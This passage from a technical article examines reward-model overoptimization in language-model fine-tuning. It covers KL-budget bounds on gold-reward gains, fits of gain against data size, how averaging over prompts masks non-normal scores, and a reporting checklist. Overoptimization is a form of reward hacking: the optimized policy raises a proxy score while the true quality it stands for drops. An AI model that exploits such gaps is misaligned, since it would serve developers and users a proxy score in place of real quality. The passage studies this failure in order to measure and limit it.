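The two parts of the bound have separate proofs. For normal rewards, a policy with KL budget K gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the data provide no information about the rest. The expected maximum of m independent normal rewards is at most σ√(2 log m), and the paper's version of this argument adds the 1.

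The paper also constructs datasets and policies that come close to the bound. Each dataset contains comparisons of every pair among about √(2M) responses, and for large KL budgets the policies reach at least 1/√2 of the bound. Noisy labels leave the upper bound unchanged. The theory suggests letting the KL budget grow like log(pM), so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They evaluated each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. They measured gains from each prompt's mean, which removes the offsets, but divided all the gains by the same gold standard deviation. A prompt whose gold rewards vary three times as much as another's therefore has about three times the influence on the average.

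For each M, they took the highest average gold gain over all values of n and fitted a + b√(log M) to these maxima. The fits therefore test how the gain depends on data but not on K.

| Proxy and labels (best-of-n) | R², √(log M) | R², log M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 |

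Across all ten settings, the √(log M) fits had R² values from 0.947 to 0.992. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, with R² values of 0.571 and 0.803 in the first setting. The evidence against log M is much weaker. With exact labels, statistical tests favored √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish them in any setting with the smallest proxy. Over this range of M, √(log M) is almost linear in log M, with a squared correlation of about 0.998. The fits also have a free intercept and slope, whereas the theoretical bound has no intercept. Because M grew by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000 with 300 comparisons each, the trend could reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

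### Why a good average fit does not confirm normality

The scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues plotted separately were not normally distributed, yet the averaged curves fitted well. Averaging over prompts can easily hide such departures from normality. The next table uses a hypothetical set of prompts, 68% with uniformly distributed scores and 32% with exponentially distributed scores. It gives the average best-of-n gain in the score used for selection, in per-prompt standard deviations.

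| n | Uniform prompts | Exponential prompts | Average of the mixed set | Normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 2.38 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 3.74 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 6.49 | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| 8,192 | 1.73 | 8.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The average stays within 4% of the normal curve throughout. A developer who relied on the average would keep sampling on the uniform prompts long after the gains had stopped, and would badly underestimate the extreme scores on the exponential prompts.

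Differences in scale also have little effect on average fits. Aouad and colleagues repeated their test with exponential tilting, the reweighting by e^(r/b) described earlier, using the proxy score as r and the same b for all prompts. Unlike best-of-n, this moves the policy further on prompts with a larger proxy scale. The fits hardly changed, with an R² of 0.991 instead of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with exact labels.

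The proxy curves in the same study may also not be comparable with one another. Each proxy's gain is measured in pooled standard deviations, which depend on the between-prompt share of variance. If that share changes with the amount of training data, the curves for different proxies have different units.

Gao and colleagues give an example of how irregularly the gold score can change with optimization on a single prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose the right answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a response about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 chose one about a pothole, with 0.55. The smooth curve d(α − βd) averages over many prompts like this one, so it can't be used to decide where to stop optimizing on a particular prompt.

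Two tests are more demanding than R² on the average curve. One is to fit the model on some prompts and some values of n, then predict the gains on other prompts at larger n. Gao and colleagues did the larger-n part of this test with their best-of-n formula. The other is to plot average centered gold reward against standardized proxy reward within prompts. If the curve bends down at high proxy rewards for ordinary samples, best-of-n alone will eventually overoptimize. If it stays straight but reinforcement learning still lowers gold reward, the likely cause is kinds of responses that the starting policy almost never produced.

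### What to report

Readers can check and reuse a fitted model of overoptimization if its authors report the following:

- the policy and sampling settings, the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt, and the largest n
- the zero point and unit of both scores, including whether each standard deviation comes from single prompts or from the pool
- the between-prompt share for the proxy and for gold
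- the slope and correlation of gold and proxy within prompts, next to the pooled values
- the share of prompts on which the proxy and gold have a zero or negative correlation
- the spread of the aligned errors at low, middle and high gold scores
- tail plots for single prompts, with the number of responses behind each
- gold gains in points and in per-prompt standard deviations, with curves for a dozen randomly chosen prompts
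- the rival formulas, the number of free parameters in each, and their errors on data not used for fitting
- for reinforcement learning, the group size, the divisor for the advantages, and the type and weight of the divergence penalty
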